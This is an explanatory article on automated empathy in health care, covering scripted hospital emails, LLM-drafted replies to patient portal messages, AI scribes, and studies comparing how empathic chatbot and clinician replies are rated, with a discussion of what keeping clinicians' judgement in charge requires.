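# Automated empathy in health care: the duty to augment clinicians' judgement rather than replace it

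## What empathy in medicine is and how it is automated

Automated empathy is empathic language or behaviour that software produces, prompts or selects in patient care. The term covers a hospital's scripted email asking how a patient feels today, a program that flags a distressed message for a nurse, and a chatbot that consoles someone directly. Companies were selling it to American hospitals under roughly that name by 2016. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that generate replies in ordinary language, have since removed the need for a script. Much of the debate concerns the principle that software should augment clinicians' judgement rather than replace it. Software augments that judgement when it informs or assists a clinician who decides whether, when and how to express empathy, and replaces it when it makes those decisions and addresses the patient on its own.

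### Empathy and its neighbours

Clinical empathy has a cognitive part, which is understanding a patient's feelings and situation, and an affective part, which is sharing those feelings to some degree or being concerned about them. It also includes expressing both in words and action, because a doctor who understands a patient's fear and feels for them but says nothing leaves the patient no better off. Mercer and Reynolds (2002), in *Empathy and quality of care*, say the clinician should communicate the understanding, check that it is accurate, and act on it helpfully.

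Scholars disagree most about the affective part of empathy. The psychologist Mohammadreza Hojat defines empathy in patient care as mainly cognitive, consisting of an understanding of the patient's suffering, a capacity to communicate that understanding, and an intention to help. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a national study of American medical students, adopts that definition and classes emotional reactions as sympathy. Guidi and Traversa (2021), in *Empathy in patient care*, connect the preference for cool understanding with "detached concern", a professional ideal of the 1950s and 1960s under which doctors cared about patients without becoming emotionally involved. Its defenders feared that feeling would cloud judgement and wear doctors out. Guidi and Traversa reply that a doctor who only simulates the patient's point of view is limited to what that doctor can imagine. The definition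 matters for software because a program without feelings cannot have empathy if empathy requires being moved, whereas under Hojat's definition the question is whether the program understands anything or intends to help.

An example shows how empathy differs from the things people confuse with it. Suppose a patient writes: "My scan is on Thursday and I haven't slept since you booked it. How long until I hear?" A clinician could reply in several ways.

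| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Politeness | "Thank you for getting in touch. Results usually take five working days." |
| Sympathy | "I'm so sorry. This must be awful for you." |
| Empathy | "It sounds as though the not knowing is what keeps you awake, more than the scan itself. Have I got that right?" |
| Compassion | "The not knowing is clearly keeping you awake. I've asked radiology to read the scan the same day, and I'll ring you on Friday morning whatever it shows." |

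A polite reply would suit any patient with a scan. A sympathetic reply expresses concern from an outsider's perspective, which some patients dislike. In *Sympathy, empathy, and compassion*, Sinclair, Beamer and colleagues (2017) interviewed 53 hospital inpatients with advanced cancer, most of whom described sympathy as unwanted pity. One called it "probably one of the easiest emotions to fake". The patients found empathy helpful but valued compassion most, because it added action and small kindnesses beyond what duty required. Empathy and compassion overlap, however, because Mercer and Reynolds include helpful action in empathy.

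Researchers also draw the line between empathy and sympathy differently. Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, count "I'm sorry you have to deal with that" as a high-empathy reply, while Sinclair and colleagues give "I'm so sorry" as an example of sympathy. People dying in hospital may well hear those words differently from people writing to a family doctor about a prescription. But anyone who scores a program's replies for empathy has to decide whether such apologies count, and a program that opens every message with one will score much higher under Shetty and Gregor's scheme than under Sinclair's.

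### What empathy does for patients, and why they often go without

Patients of empathic doctors tend to report better health. In *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024) followed 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. Patients of very empathic physicians reported less pain, better function and better quality of life than patients of slightly empathic ones, and empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or spinal surgery were. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who gave their general practitioner a high empathy score had about six times the odds of a better result on "enablement", a measure of how able they felt to cope with their illness. The odds were nearly the same by telephone as face to face, so being in the same room may not be essential.

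These are associations, and a patient who is recovering may think better of the doctor. In randomised trials, which deal with that problem, more empathic consultations reduced pain and anxiety and increased satisfaction, but only by a small amount.

However large the benefit of empathy is, many patients never get it. Shetty and colleagues examined 1,100 messages that patients of Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, sent to family practice clinics between 2018 and 2023. They found that 52% of the messages contained at least one "empathic opportunity", a statement of emotion, progress or difficulty that gives the clinician a chance to respond with empathy. Of the 483 replies clinicians sent to those messages, 64 (13%) expressed empathy. Outright dismissal was rare. About two-thirds of the replies dealt with the problem only in a practical way, which may be all the patient wants when the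 request is simple. Others were harder to excuse. When one patient described months of worsening pain and wrote, "This can't just be the way it is," the reply was, "Come in for an appointment in person. Please call to schedule."

Doctors also do not respond to most such openings in face-to-face consultations, so the medium does not fully explain the problem. Workload is part of the explanation. Patients' messages to their clinicians rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and the number sent per patient who wrote rose from 2.2 to 5.4 a year (HIT Consultant, 2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work. But Shetty and colleagues note that an empathic sentence takes seconds to type, and suspect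 that clinicians have come to treat the inbox as a place for exchanging information and finishing tasks.

### HealthLoop and the scripted email

The first businesses to sell automated empathy did so without language models. HealthLoop, a Californian company founded by the San Francisco internist Jordan Shlain, offered to "automate" physician empathy. *Hospitals Employ Email 'Empathy' To Help Doctors And Patients Keep In Touch*, a KFF Health News story from February 2016, quotes Cara Waller, chief executive of the Newport Orthopedic Institute, as saying that the idea "almost made me nauseous" when the company approached her. She signed up nonetheless. Her surgeons performed as many as 500 operations a year and could not follow up every patient every day. There was also a financial incentive, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid more to providers with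 satisfied patients and penalised hospitals that readmitted too many.

The product sent patients a daily email from their surgeon, timed to the stages of preparation and recovery. Newport's surgeons wrote their own scripts, but other clinics could use the company's. A typical message began, "How are you? Let me know so I can make sure you're okay", and continued with a few set questions. The answers went to a dashboard where staff could see who was doing badly, and a worrying answer could prompt a call from the office.

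David Larson, a 66-year-old recovering from knee surgery, answered yes to an emailed question about whether he had calf pain. His doctor's office phoned and told him to come in at once, and an ultrasound showed a blood clot that might have killed him. Larson sometimes found the emails a nuisance ("Oh brother, they're contacting me again") but thought they were more than worth it. His case is a single anecdote, and it supports a narrower claim than the sales pitch. The clot was found because he was asked a well-chosen question and a member of staff read his answer and phoned him. The emails' warm tone may have helped to keep him answering, but nobody tested that.

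Thomas Vail, who was trying the system with orthopaedic patients at the University of California, San Francisco, thought it helped doctors avoid overlooking things but said it was no substitute for talking face to face. Shlain reasoned that "every human has the same kind of trajectory of concerns and anxieties" about medical situations. That may be nearly true after a knee replacement, and a script depends on it because somebody has to write the words before knowing what the patient will say.

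### How a language model words empathy without a script

An LLM composes its reply after the patient writes. In training, it processes a vast amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next word or word fragment from the ones before. That text includes condolence letters, support forums and advice columns, so the model comes to reflect which sentences usually follow an account of fear or pain. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers. Where raters prefer attentive, considerate replies, this training makes such wording more likely.

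When a clinic uses the model, the surrounding software assembles a prompt containing instructions (be courteous, acknowledge the patient's worry, do not diagnose), the patient's message and perhaps some of the medical record. The model generates the answer piece by piece, each time choosing among likely continuations of the text so far. In the scan example, "I haven't slept" makes a phrase like "waiting for a scan can be very stressful" far more probable than it would be in answer to a question about parking. Changing the instructions also changes the tone of the answer.

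The model's reply can fit one patient's circumstances, which HealthLoop's emails could not do. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare such replies with clinicians' own, and readers in several of them rated the chatbots' replies as more empathic. But the model can write the compassionate reply in the table as easily as the polite one, even if nobody has spoken to radiology or will ring on Friday. Those actions require someone to connect the model to the clinic's systems, or to read the draft and act on it.

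### Four kinds of use

Software can enter the exchange at four points, and the clinician's part is different at each.

Some programs scan patients' messages for signs of distress and alert staff, who decide what to do. Researchers have built models that detect signs of a mental health crisis in these messages, and more recently have used LLMs to identify emergencies as messages arrive. Guo and colleagues reviewed 366 American studies and describe most of the work on sorting and prioritising messages as retrospective analysis or small pilots, so this use is probably still uncommon in daily practice.

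In empathy coaching, the clinician writes and the software comments. For patients' messages, at least, this seems to be mostly at the planning stage. The closest thing to it in use in Guo and colleagues' review is automated feedback on how complex a message is, which helps clinicians write more clearly. Shetty and colleagues offer their coding scheme as groundwork for AI that would measure and help improve empathy across a health system's messages.

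Some software drafts replies to patients' messages, which the clinician then edits, sends or discards. This is the best-documented use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said they used AI this way, up from 9% in 2024. The share is higher among health systems, which can adopt a tool that only some of their doctors have or want: 36% had adopted draft replies in 2026, an increase of 80% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a large health system in New York City produced a draft for every incoming message, but the 75 professionals studied used only about a fifth of the drafts.

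Some programs talk to patients directly, without a clinician in between. *Artificial Empathy in Therapy and Healthcare* (Jia, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveys robots and on-screen characters built for this. Pepper, a humanoid robot, greeted 24 people recovering from strokes, gave them exercise instructions and told them how they were doing. These trials are small, but software that addresses patients is spreading by other routes. Among physicians in the American Medical Association survey who thought a given tool relevant to their work, 40% expected that by the end of 2026 they would have AI that gives patients health recommendations and helps them look after themselves, and 50% expected to have AI that drafts replies. Patients also consult general-purpose chatbots on their own. Thirty per cent of the physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said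 that most of their patients told them so. Those numbers are doctors' guesses, but they suggest that patients receive a good deal of machine-written comfort that no clinic arranged.

Products can combine these uses. HealthLoop addressed patients directly, in words a clinician had approved months earlier, and also detected problems for staff to follow up.

### The portal message and the draft reply

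Most of the evidence on automated empathy in clinics comes from patient portals, the secure websites or apps through which patients see their test results, book appointments and write to their care team. American hospitals and practices adopted portals widely after a 2009 federal law promoted electronic health records. A patient's message, called a portal message, resembles an email but is part of the medical record. Clinics intend these messages for matters that are not urgent, though patients do not always know or share this intention. Medicare lets clinicians bill for some of these exchanges if they involve a medical decision and take more than five minutes over a week.

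Patients usually address their messages to a particular doctor, but someone else may answer. At Geisinger, physicians sent 57% of replies, and another 28% came from office accounts shared by nurses, medical assistants and clerical staff. Subjects range from refills and appointments to test results, new symptoms and bereavement, and one message often covers several. Shetty and colleagues found that patients expressed emotion through capital letters, exclamation marks and the word "ugh", which are most of the emotional cues available to a reader who can't see or hear the patient.

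A draft reply is an AI system's proposed answer to a patient's message. In the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mostly worked in the inbox of Epic, a widely used electronic record system, often with OpenAI's GPT-4 adapted to the institution. When a message comes in, the software sends its text to the model along with the institution's instructions. Some systems add material from the record, such as the doctor's most recent assessment and plan, which tends to improve the draft. The draft then appears beside the patient's message. The clinician can edit it or write a reply from scratch, and nothing reaches the patient until the clinician presses send.

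In the New York system, the software drafted replies before anyone had decided whether a reply was needed, and 80% of the messages it drafted replies to were never answered. When a clinician uses a draft, the patient receives a single message under the clinician's name. If that message expresses concern, the patient cannot tell from the text whether the clinician wrote those words, read and agreed with them, or merely did not delete them.

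## What "augment, not replace" asks for, and of whom

Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) state the principle plainly in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*. They trained programs to predict whether a patient's question calls for an empathic answer, and they offer the work "to augment, not replace, clinician empathy judgments". They add that clinicians "must retain final authority over how and when empathy is expressed." They also want a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect, and they want the software to show clinicians the reasons for its suggestions.

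The rule is narrower than the aim because it covers how and when to express empathy but not whether to express it, which is what the team's programs predict. Deciding that a patient needs comfort is surely an empathy judgement, yet a clinic could obey the rule while letting software make that decision, as long as a clinician chose the wording and timing.

Answering a patient's message involves three tasks, and software can take over any of them without the others. Suppose a nurse answers the patient who had not slept since the clinic booked the scan. She has to recognise that the message calls for more than a date and judge what kind of response would help. She also has to find the words and deliver them, which includes choosing between a portal message and a phone call and deciding whether the reply can wait until the afternoon. HealthLoop's emails automated only delivery, a drafting tool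 does only the wording, and a program that flags distressed messages does only some of the judging.

### Approval or judgement

"Augment, not replace" can mean two things. In the weak version, a clinician must approve anything sent to the patient. In the strong version, the clinician must also decide whether the patient needs empathy and what kind.

| | Weak version | Strong version | Replacement |
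|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether empathy is needed | Software decides, and a clinician may object | A clinician decides, perhaps after a prompt from software | Software decides |
| Wording | Software drafts and a clinician approves | Either may draft, and a clinician makes the words fit the judgement | Software writes |
| Delivery | The message goes out once a clinician approves it | A clinician chooses the time and the channel | Software sends |

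The difference shows when a draft contains no mistakes. Suppose the software treats the message about the scan as a question about timing and proposes the merely polite reply, that results usually take five working days. A nurse with forty messages to clear checks the number, finds it correct and presses send. The clinic has fully met the weak version. But nobody has considered whether "I haven't slept" needed an answer, because the draft doesn't address it and approving a draft only involves checking what it says. To meet the strong version, the nurse would have to read the patient's message and form her own view of it, whatever the draft contained.

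If clinicians must read and think about every message as carefully as before, a drafting system saves them only the typing, which removes part of the reason for buying it. Defenders of the weak version can also point out that the Geisinger clinicians did not respond to most openings for empathy, so the strong version protects a judgement that clinicians often don't exercise.

This is a good argument for prompting clinicians, but a weaker one for deciding on their behalf. A note beside the message could point out that the patient has mentioned not sleeping and leave the nurse to decide what to do about it. If the draft already includes a sentence of sympathy, that decision has been made for her unless she deletes it. The strong version allows the note, but allows the sentence only if the nurse has first decided that the patient needs one.

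### Between a ban and a substitute

The principle is part of a wider position on AI in medicine. In the philosophy dissertation *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) calls this position the assistive approach and compares it with two rivals. One rival, the "neo-luddite" approach, would keep AI out of health care altogether. Its supporters can point to biased algorithms, breaches of confidentiality, clinicians who grow dependent on AI, and systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Hirmiz takes these worries seriously but does not think they justify doing without AI. In the case of empathy, a ban would rule out even a program that alerts a nurse to a desperate message, which is hard to defend when so many messages get a purely practical reply.

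The goal of the other rival, the substitutive approach, is for AI eventually to replace human clinicians. Hirmiz rejects it partly because she doubts that AI can show compassion, earn trust or recognise patients as subjects whose reasons count. She also argues that AI is poor at catching its own errors, and that substitution could leave harmed patients with nobody they could properly hold responsible.

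Her definitions are useful because they concern authority rather than technical ability. A technology is substitutive if people permanently transfer to it a role's decision-making authority, its duties and the responsibility for the results. It is assistive if it has less authority than the person it helps, carries only some of the duties and less of the responsibility, and mainly does tasks that person delegates. A technology must meet every condition to count as either, so some arrangements are neither. Hirmiz imagines a law under which clinicians work as they do now but may act only once an AI system approves. A health system that held back every reply until software scored it as warm enough would be a small version of this, because clinicians would still write the replies but no longer have final authority over them.

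Several assistive tools can also add up to a substitute. In Hirmiz's example of an anaesthesiologist, one program explains the risks to the patient, another draws up a plan, and others monitor vital signs, give drugs during the operation and prescribe them afterwards. Each saves the doctor some work, but together they leave the doctor nothing to do. A clinic could likewise automate its inbox through steps that don't individually look like replacement, first buying a program to detect distress, then one to draft replies, and later switching on automatic sending for messages that the software rated as low risk.

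Hirmiz concludes that substitution is "a social and organizational matter", so it can't be determined from a machine's specifications alone. The same drafting tool may support a nurse's judgement in a clinic that gives her four minutes for each message and replace it in one that gives her twenty seconds. Hirmiz's definitions do not fully capture this. She counts a system as assistive as long as the clinician decides whether to defer to it, and the hurried nurse still makes that decision. The assistive position alone is therefore compatible with the weak version. Hirmiz's account of a clinician's duties points towards the strong version. She defines compassion as empathy towards the patient, used for the patient's wellbeing, and a nurse who merely approves a draft may not have felt or understood anything.

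### Different tasks need different parts of empathy

Some tasks may need less from the clinician than others. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) break empathy into 17 elements, such as knowing what someone believes, knowing what they feel, responding emotionally oneself, and being motivated by their welfare. They then ask which of these elements AI would need in three medical uses.

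Their online medical question answerer is meant to help people take in the advice, follow it and feel able to ask again. Such a system may only need to gauge roughly whether the person is upset and acknowledge that, without working out exactly what they are thinking.

A care assistant helps people who are old, disabled or cognitively impaired. New York State has used a robot called ElliQ to remind older people to take their medicines. This work requires more exact knowledge. A system that guides a disoriented man home has to detect whether he has noticed the traffic lights and can hear its instructions. It does not need feelings, though people might respond better if it imitated feelings, or might find the imitation eerie.

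The care provider is different because the patient has to feel cared for, as in psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness. By Schaich Borg and Read's criteria, this requires real feelings about the patient's welfare that lead to action on the patient's behalf. Nobody knows how to build a machine that has such feelings. Schaich Borg and Read acknowledge that researchers lack the evidence to say which elements are necessary in which setting, so their sorting is a reasoned proposal that still needs testing.

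If it is roughly right, the principle requires more in some of these tasks than in others. When answering a routine medical question, the empathy is mostly in the wording, and a clinic loses little if software does the wording and a clinician approves it. In long-term care, patients benefit from believing that somebody has understood them and is concerned, and only the strong version gives them good reason to believe it. Care assistants fit neither version neatly, because a machine that talks to someone all day produces far too many sentences for anyone to approve. Clinicians have to use their judgement beforehand, by deciding what the machine may talk about and when it must call a person, and afterwards, by checking how the patient is getting on.

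A clinic can't sort its messages by subject alone, though, because a patient can change the task partway through a message. Someone may ask a routine question about the maximum dose of a painkiller and then add, "not that it matters much any more", which may be a sign of suicidal thoughts.

### Whether saved time reaches the patient

Advocates of AI in medicine often promise more empathy by an indirect route, in which the software does the paperwork and the doctor has time to be kind. The argument has four premises:

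1. Clinicians show less empathy than they could because documentation and other routine work take up their time.
2. AI can do enough of that work to free some of the time.
3. The freed time goes to patients.
4. Clinicians use it to listen to patients and respond to them.

Whether AI can free time is mainly a question of technology, but that time will go to empathy only where institutions choose to use it that way. Whoever controls the schedule can fill the time with another appointment, and health systems short of money have strong reasons to do so. At Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust whose poor care became a national scandal, managers were under heavy pressure to balance the books and raise productivity. Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry, later warned that it could happen again. The promise of more empathy also assumes that health systems and patients will keep valuing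 it, but if AI makes medicine faster and more accurate, they may come to value speed and accuracy more and empathy less.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to correct, offer the best test so far. They do not produce empathic language, but hospitals have adopted them quickly and researchers have measured their effects.

Scribes save clinicians little time. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, or about 40 seconds per patient if appointments last 20 minutes. Their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. They also saw about one extra patient every two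 weeks, although none of the five systems required them to book more. The researchers did not track how adopters used the rest of the saved time, but suggest that some of it went on checking notes and answering patients' messages. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence that scribes reduce documentation time as low in certainty.

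An AI scribe may help doctors pay more attention to patients even if it doesn't save time. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observed 169 consultations in person in Singapore. Doctors looked at their patients for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it, while the length of consultations hardly changed. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. This is a more plausible route to empathy than saving time, because a doctor who isn't typing can notice a patient's face without needing a longer consultation. But the study followed only nine doctors, all experienced users of the tool, who chose which clinic sessions to use it in and knew they were being timed.

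Results from Dutch general practice are less encouraging. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with 12 doctors who were new to scribes. Documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation, but patients' ratings of communication and of their experience did not change. Most of the doctors said they had barely typed during consultations before, so the scribe could free little of their attention for patients. One used the saved time to deal with more complaints in the same appointment, and others spent it on running the practice. Another became less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries less accurate. This suggests that a tool meant to free up conversation can also restrict it, though it is only one doctor's experience.

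*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also found no change in patient satisfaction at an American medical group. Clinicians are more enthusiastic. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. Clinicians' rating of their own ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10, and the share reporting burnout fell from 52% to 39%. They also became slightly more willing to add an urgent patient to their list. The study had no comparison group, some of its authors worked for the company that made the scribe, and 40% of those who enrolled did not complete both surveys.

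A British trial shows how one tool can serve both purposes. GOSH, the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London, led an evaluation of a scribe called TORTUS at nine National Health Service (NHS) sites, and reported that time spent directly with patients rose by 23.5% while appointments became 8.2% shorter. The 23.5% is the rise in the median share of the appointment spent on direct care, from 70.0% to 86.5%, according to the developer's account of the outpatient results, TORTUS's *More time with the patient. Less time with the keyboard*. The median appointment shrank from 18.4 minutes to 16.9. Multiplying these figures gives a rough gain of 1.7 minutes with the patient, or about 13%, which would still be worth having. In emergency departments, however, staff saw 13.4% more patients per shift, and one London hospital chose that result for its headline, in St George's *Emergency department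 clinicians able to see more patients*. Shorter queues are good for patients too, but a department that uses the saved time to see more patients has less left for listening to each one.

Payment also encourages American clinics to increase volume. The University of California, San Francisco, reported that its physicians who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure of work on which Medicare bases payment, and had 0.8 more patient encounters a week than those who did not. The researchers could not tell how much of the additional billing came from extra care and how much from different coding.

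None of these studies measured empathy. Farrar (2026) interviewed the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman for *How to Care for Patients in AI-Driven Medicine*. Kleinman says that health systems measure efficiency and profit but almost nothing of what he means by care, such as being fully present and listening closely. He thinks AI might help to measure some of it. Until someone does, hospitals can report how much time they saved without knowing whether patients noticed a difference.

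### Who owes what

"Clinicians must retain final authority" sounds like an instruction to clinicians, but much of what it requires is outside their control.

Developers decide what a clinician sees and what happens by default. If the strong version is the goal, they should make it easy to read the patient's message before the draft, show why the software flagged the patient as distressed, and make discarding a draft as quick as sending it. Schaich Borg and Read add a duty to tell the people who use empathic systems what those systems can and cannot do. They suggest something like a nutrition label, listing which elements of empathy a product has and which it lacks. They also warn that people may assume a system's empathy exists for their benefit when its makers designed it to serve the company. A hospital buying software that the developer has tuned to raise satisfaction scores should also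 ask whose benefit its empathy serves.

Institutions bear most of this duty because they decide how much authority to transfer to software. They choose which messages software may answer alone, how many messages a nurse must clear in an hour, and whether the time saved goes to longer appointments or more of them. Only they can see all the tools together and notice when tools meant to assist clinicians have collectively replaced their judgement. A hospital that buys drafting software and then raises the quota of replies makes the clinician's final authority nominal, even if it promises that authority in its policy.

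The clinician's own duties are to read what the patient wrote, decide whether it needs an empathic response, change or discard a draft that does not fit, and make sure that any promise in the reply is kept. Whoever has authority over a decision should be responsible for it, as in Hirmiz's definitions. It would be unfair to blame a nurse for a cold reply if her employer left her no time to think of a better one.

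### Three cases

An automatic appointment reminder raises almost no difficulty. Randhawa and colleagues class routine health management among the matters that call for no emotional response. A clinician doesn't need to approve each friendly text giving the date and place, because staff have already made that judgement for all such messages. But staff still owe patients a way of catching exceptions. A cheerful reminder about an antenatal scan would be cruel to a woman who has just miscarried, and preventing it depends more on an accurate record and a rule for cancelling reminders than on skilful wording.

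Suppose a patient, frightened by a new symptom, writes through the portal at 3 a.m., when nobody is on duty. Neither version of the principle can be applied, because there is no clinician to approve a reply or to judge whether the patient needs one. But clinicians can exercise their judgement in advance by writing an automatic reply. It can acknowledge how hard it is to wait at night, say plainly that nobody will read the message before eight, list the symptoms that need an ambulance and give the number of a nurse who can be called overnight. The software can also alert an on-call doctor if the message suggests an emergency. The reply's wording will be as general as HealthLoop's was, but the patient will know when their message will be read and how to get help sooner.

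A chatbot that talked the patient through the night would go further. Hirmiz holds that substitution is relative to a role, and by that standard a chatbot that answers every night has replaced whoever might have done the night job. She sets temporary cover apart from the kind of substitution that concerns her. Her example is a substitute teacher, who takes the class but may not change a grade, and who leaves when the regular teacher returns. The chatbot doesn't fit that exception because it does the night job permanently. Patients may still be better off with it than with no answer, which is the strongest argument for replacement. A health system that relies on that argument ought at least to count the messages that arrive at night and work out what a nurse would cost.

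The strong version is needed for news of a possible cancer, where delivery matters as much as judgement. Suppose a scan shows a mass, and software drafts a portal message that reports the finding and acknowledges how worrying it must be. The doctor reads it, agrees with every word and sends it. This satisfies the weak version, even though the patient may open the message alone in a supermarket car park. The clinic cannot rely on software to detect a need for support from the patient's words, since someone may ask about a scan result in a flat tone. Randhawa and colleagues make a similar point about prognosis, where uncertainty may deserve acknowledgement even if the patient has expressed no emotion. The doctor has to decide whether to telephone or bring the patient in, how much to say before a biopsy, and when to stop talking. Software can help beforehand by flagging the report and finding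 a longer appointment that week. Afterwards, it can draft a written summary for the doctor to check, because the patient may have taken in very little after the word "cancer".

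## Whether a machine's empathy could take the place of a clinician's

If a doctor rather than software should decide how to tell someone about a possible cancer, it is presumably because the doctor brings something to the decision that software lacks. Studies published since 2023 make this harder to assume. In most of these studies, people compared answers to patients' questions without knowing who had written them, and found the chatbot's more empathic than the clinician's. If patients would respond the same way in practice, health services need some other reason to keep asking clinicians for empathy.

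### How readers rate chatbots and clinicians

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues began this line of research in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. They took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers for free, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Licensed clinicians then rated both sets of answers blind. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, according to a later systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

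Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with clinicians for empathy. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. In the other two, both about skin conditions, dermatologists did better. The team could combine figures from 13 studies, including one of the dermatology ones. All 13 tested ChatGPT, and the standardised mean difference was 0.87 in its favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. A standardised mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales.

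If the ratings of both kinds of reply follow bell curves of equal width, with ChatGPT's centred 0.87 standard deviations above the clinicians', a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply has a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply. The clinician's reply would score higher about one time in four. The difference between two such scores has a spread √2 times that of a single score, so the 73% is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below 0.87 ÷ √2, or about 0.62.

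Results varied widely between the studies behind this average, and an estimated 97% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences rather than chance. Effects ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT when it was compared with staff who answer patients' complaints. The average advantage was 1.03 in the nine studies of GPT-4 and 0.51 in the four studies of the older GPT-3.5, though the latter was not statistically significant. Even for GPT-4, a rough calculation from the review's figures suggests that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from about zero to about two standard deviations, so a hospital could not tell from the pooled figure how its own patients would respond.

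The methods have limits too. All the comparisons used text. A Chinese hospital's system spoke its answers aloud, but the raters judged the transcripts. In every study the raters were observers rather than the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, usually a single question scored from one to five. The exception used an established questionnaire to compare ChatGPT with neurologists and found an advantage of only 0.15, although it covered just four common patient emails. Companies have also replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times since, and current models may well write better.

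The choice of human competitor may matter as much as any of this. In only two of the 15 studies were clinicians replying to their own patients with access to their records. A physician answering a stranger on Reddit can't refer to the patient's earlier care, such as a new prescription. In one of those two studies, ChatGPT beat staff answering internal medicine messages by 0.48, about half the average gap. In the other, dermatologists beat GPT-3.5. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but one would expect these results if some of what reads as empathy comes from knowing the patient.

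Chatbots also write at greater length. One study in the review found that ChatGPT's full replies to questions about breast reconstruction seemed more empathic than the surgical team's, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from them. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) examined how ChatGPT's replies differed from physicians'. Trained coders who did not know that AI was involved scored the replies to 65 of the Reddit questions for 13 features. ChatGPT validated feelings more often (a difference of 0.79 standard deviations) and gave more reassurance (0.44), but the largest difference was that the physicians' replies seemed more rushed (1.82). People also rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic when they seemed unhurried and collaborative. Some of what people rated as empathy may therefore have been the appearance of having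 time. Software can produce that appearance at almost no cost, but a hospital could also give its clinicians more time.

### When patients do the rating

Later studies have come closer to asking patients. Ruben and colleagues told 1,454 American adults to imagine that they had posted the question themselves. These readers gave ChatGPT's replies 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' replies 2.60.

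For *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (2025), Chen, Chauhan and colleagues recruited 45 people with cancer at a Toronto hospital. Each read ten questions that other people had posted about cancer, with one reply from a physician and three from versions of the chatbot Claude. The physicians averaged 2.01 out of 5 for empathy, labelled "poor" on the scale, and the chatbots averaged between 3.35 and 4.11. The researchers had prompted the highest-scoring version in several steps to reason about the patient's emotions. The patients gave both the physicians and the oldest chatbot slightly lower scores than doctors who had rated the same replies.

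The researchers had told the chatbots to keep their replies to 100 words, the physicians' average, but the replies averaged more than 150. Most of the patients were white men over 65. The team had planned to recruit 200 people but stopped at 45 because the difference was already so large.

Palliative care physicians are a harder comparison for AI, because they specialise in talking to seriously ill people. People with cancer nonetheless preferred AI-written empathic statements to theirs, according to *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 news item from the Center to Advance Palliative Care. The item gives positive language as a possible reason. Such language would have drawbacks as well as benefits in palliative care, where an honest reply sometimes can't be very positive.

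Patients may respond differently when the text is about them. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, emergency eye patients compared two discharge texts without knowing which was which. The clinician who had assessed them wrote one, and GPT wrote the other from details of the case. Patients preferred the clinician's empathy but not always the clinician's wording. Like the dermatology result, this suggests that contact with the patient helps a clinician in ways that would not show up in a comparison where the two had never met.

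Most of these studies compare a human with a machine, although a clinic can use both. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* covers replies to questions about end-of-life treatment in intensive care. AI drafts that physicians had revised scored higher than replies that physicians or the AI wrote alone, and the differences were larger for empathy than for medical validity. The researchers could not tell whether the AI draft helped or whether revising any text would have improved it.

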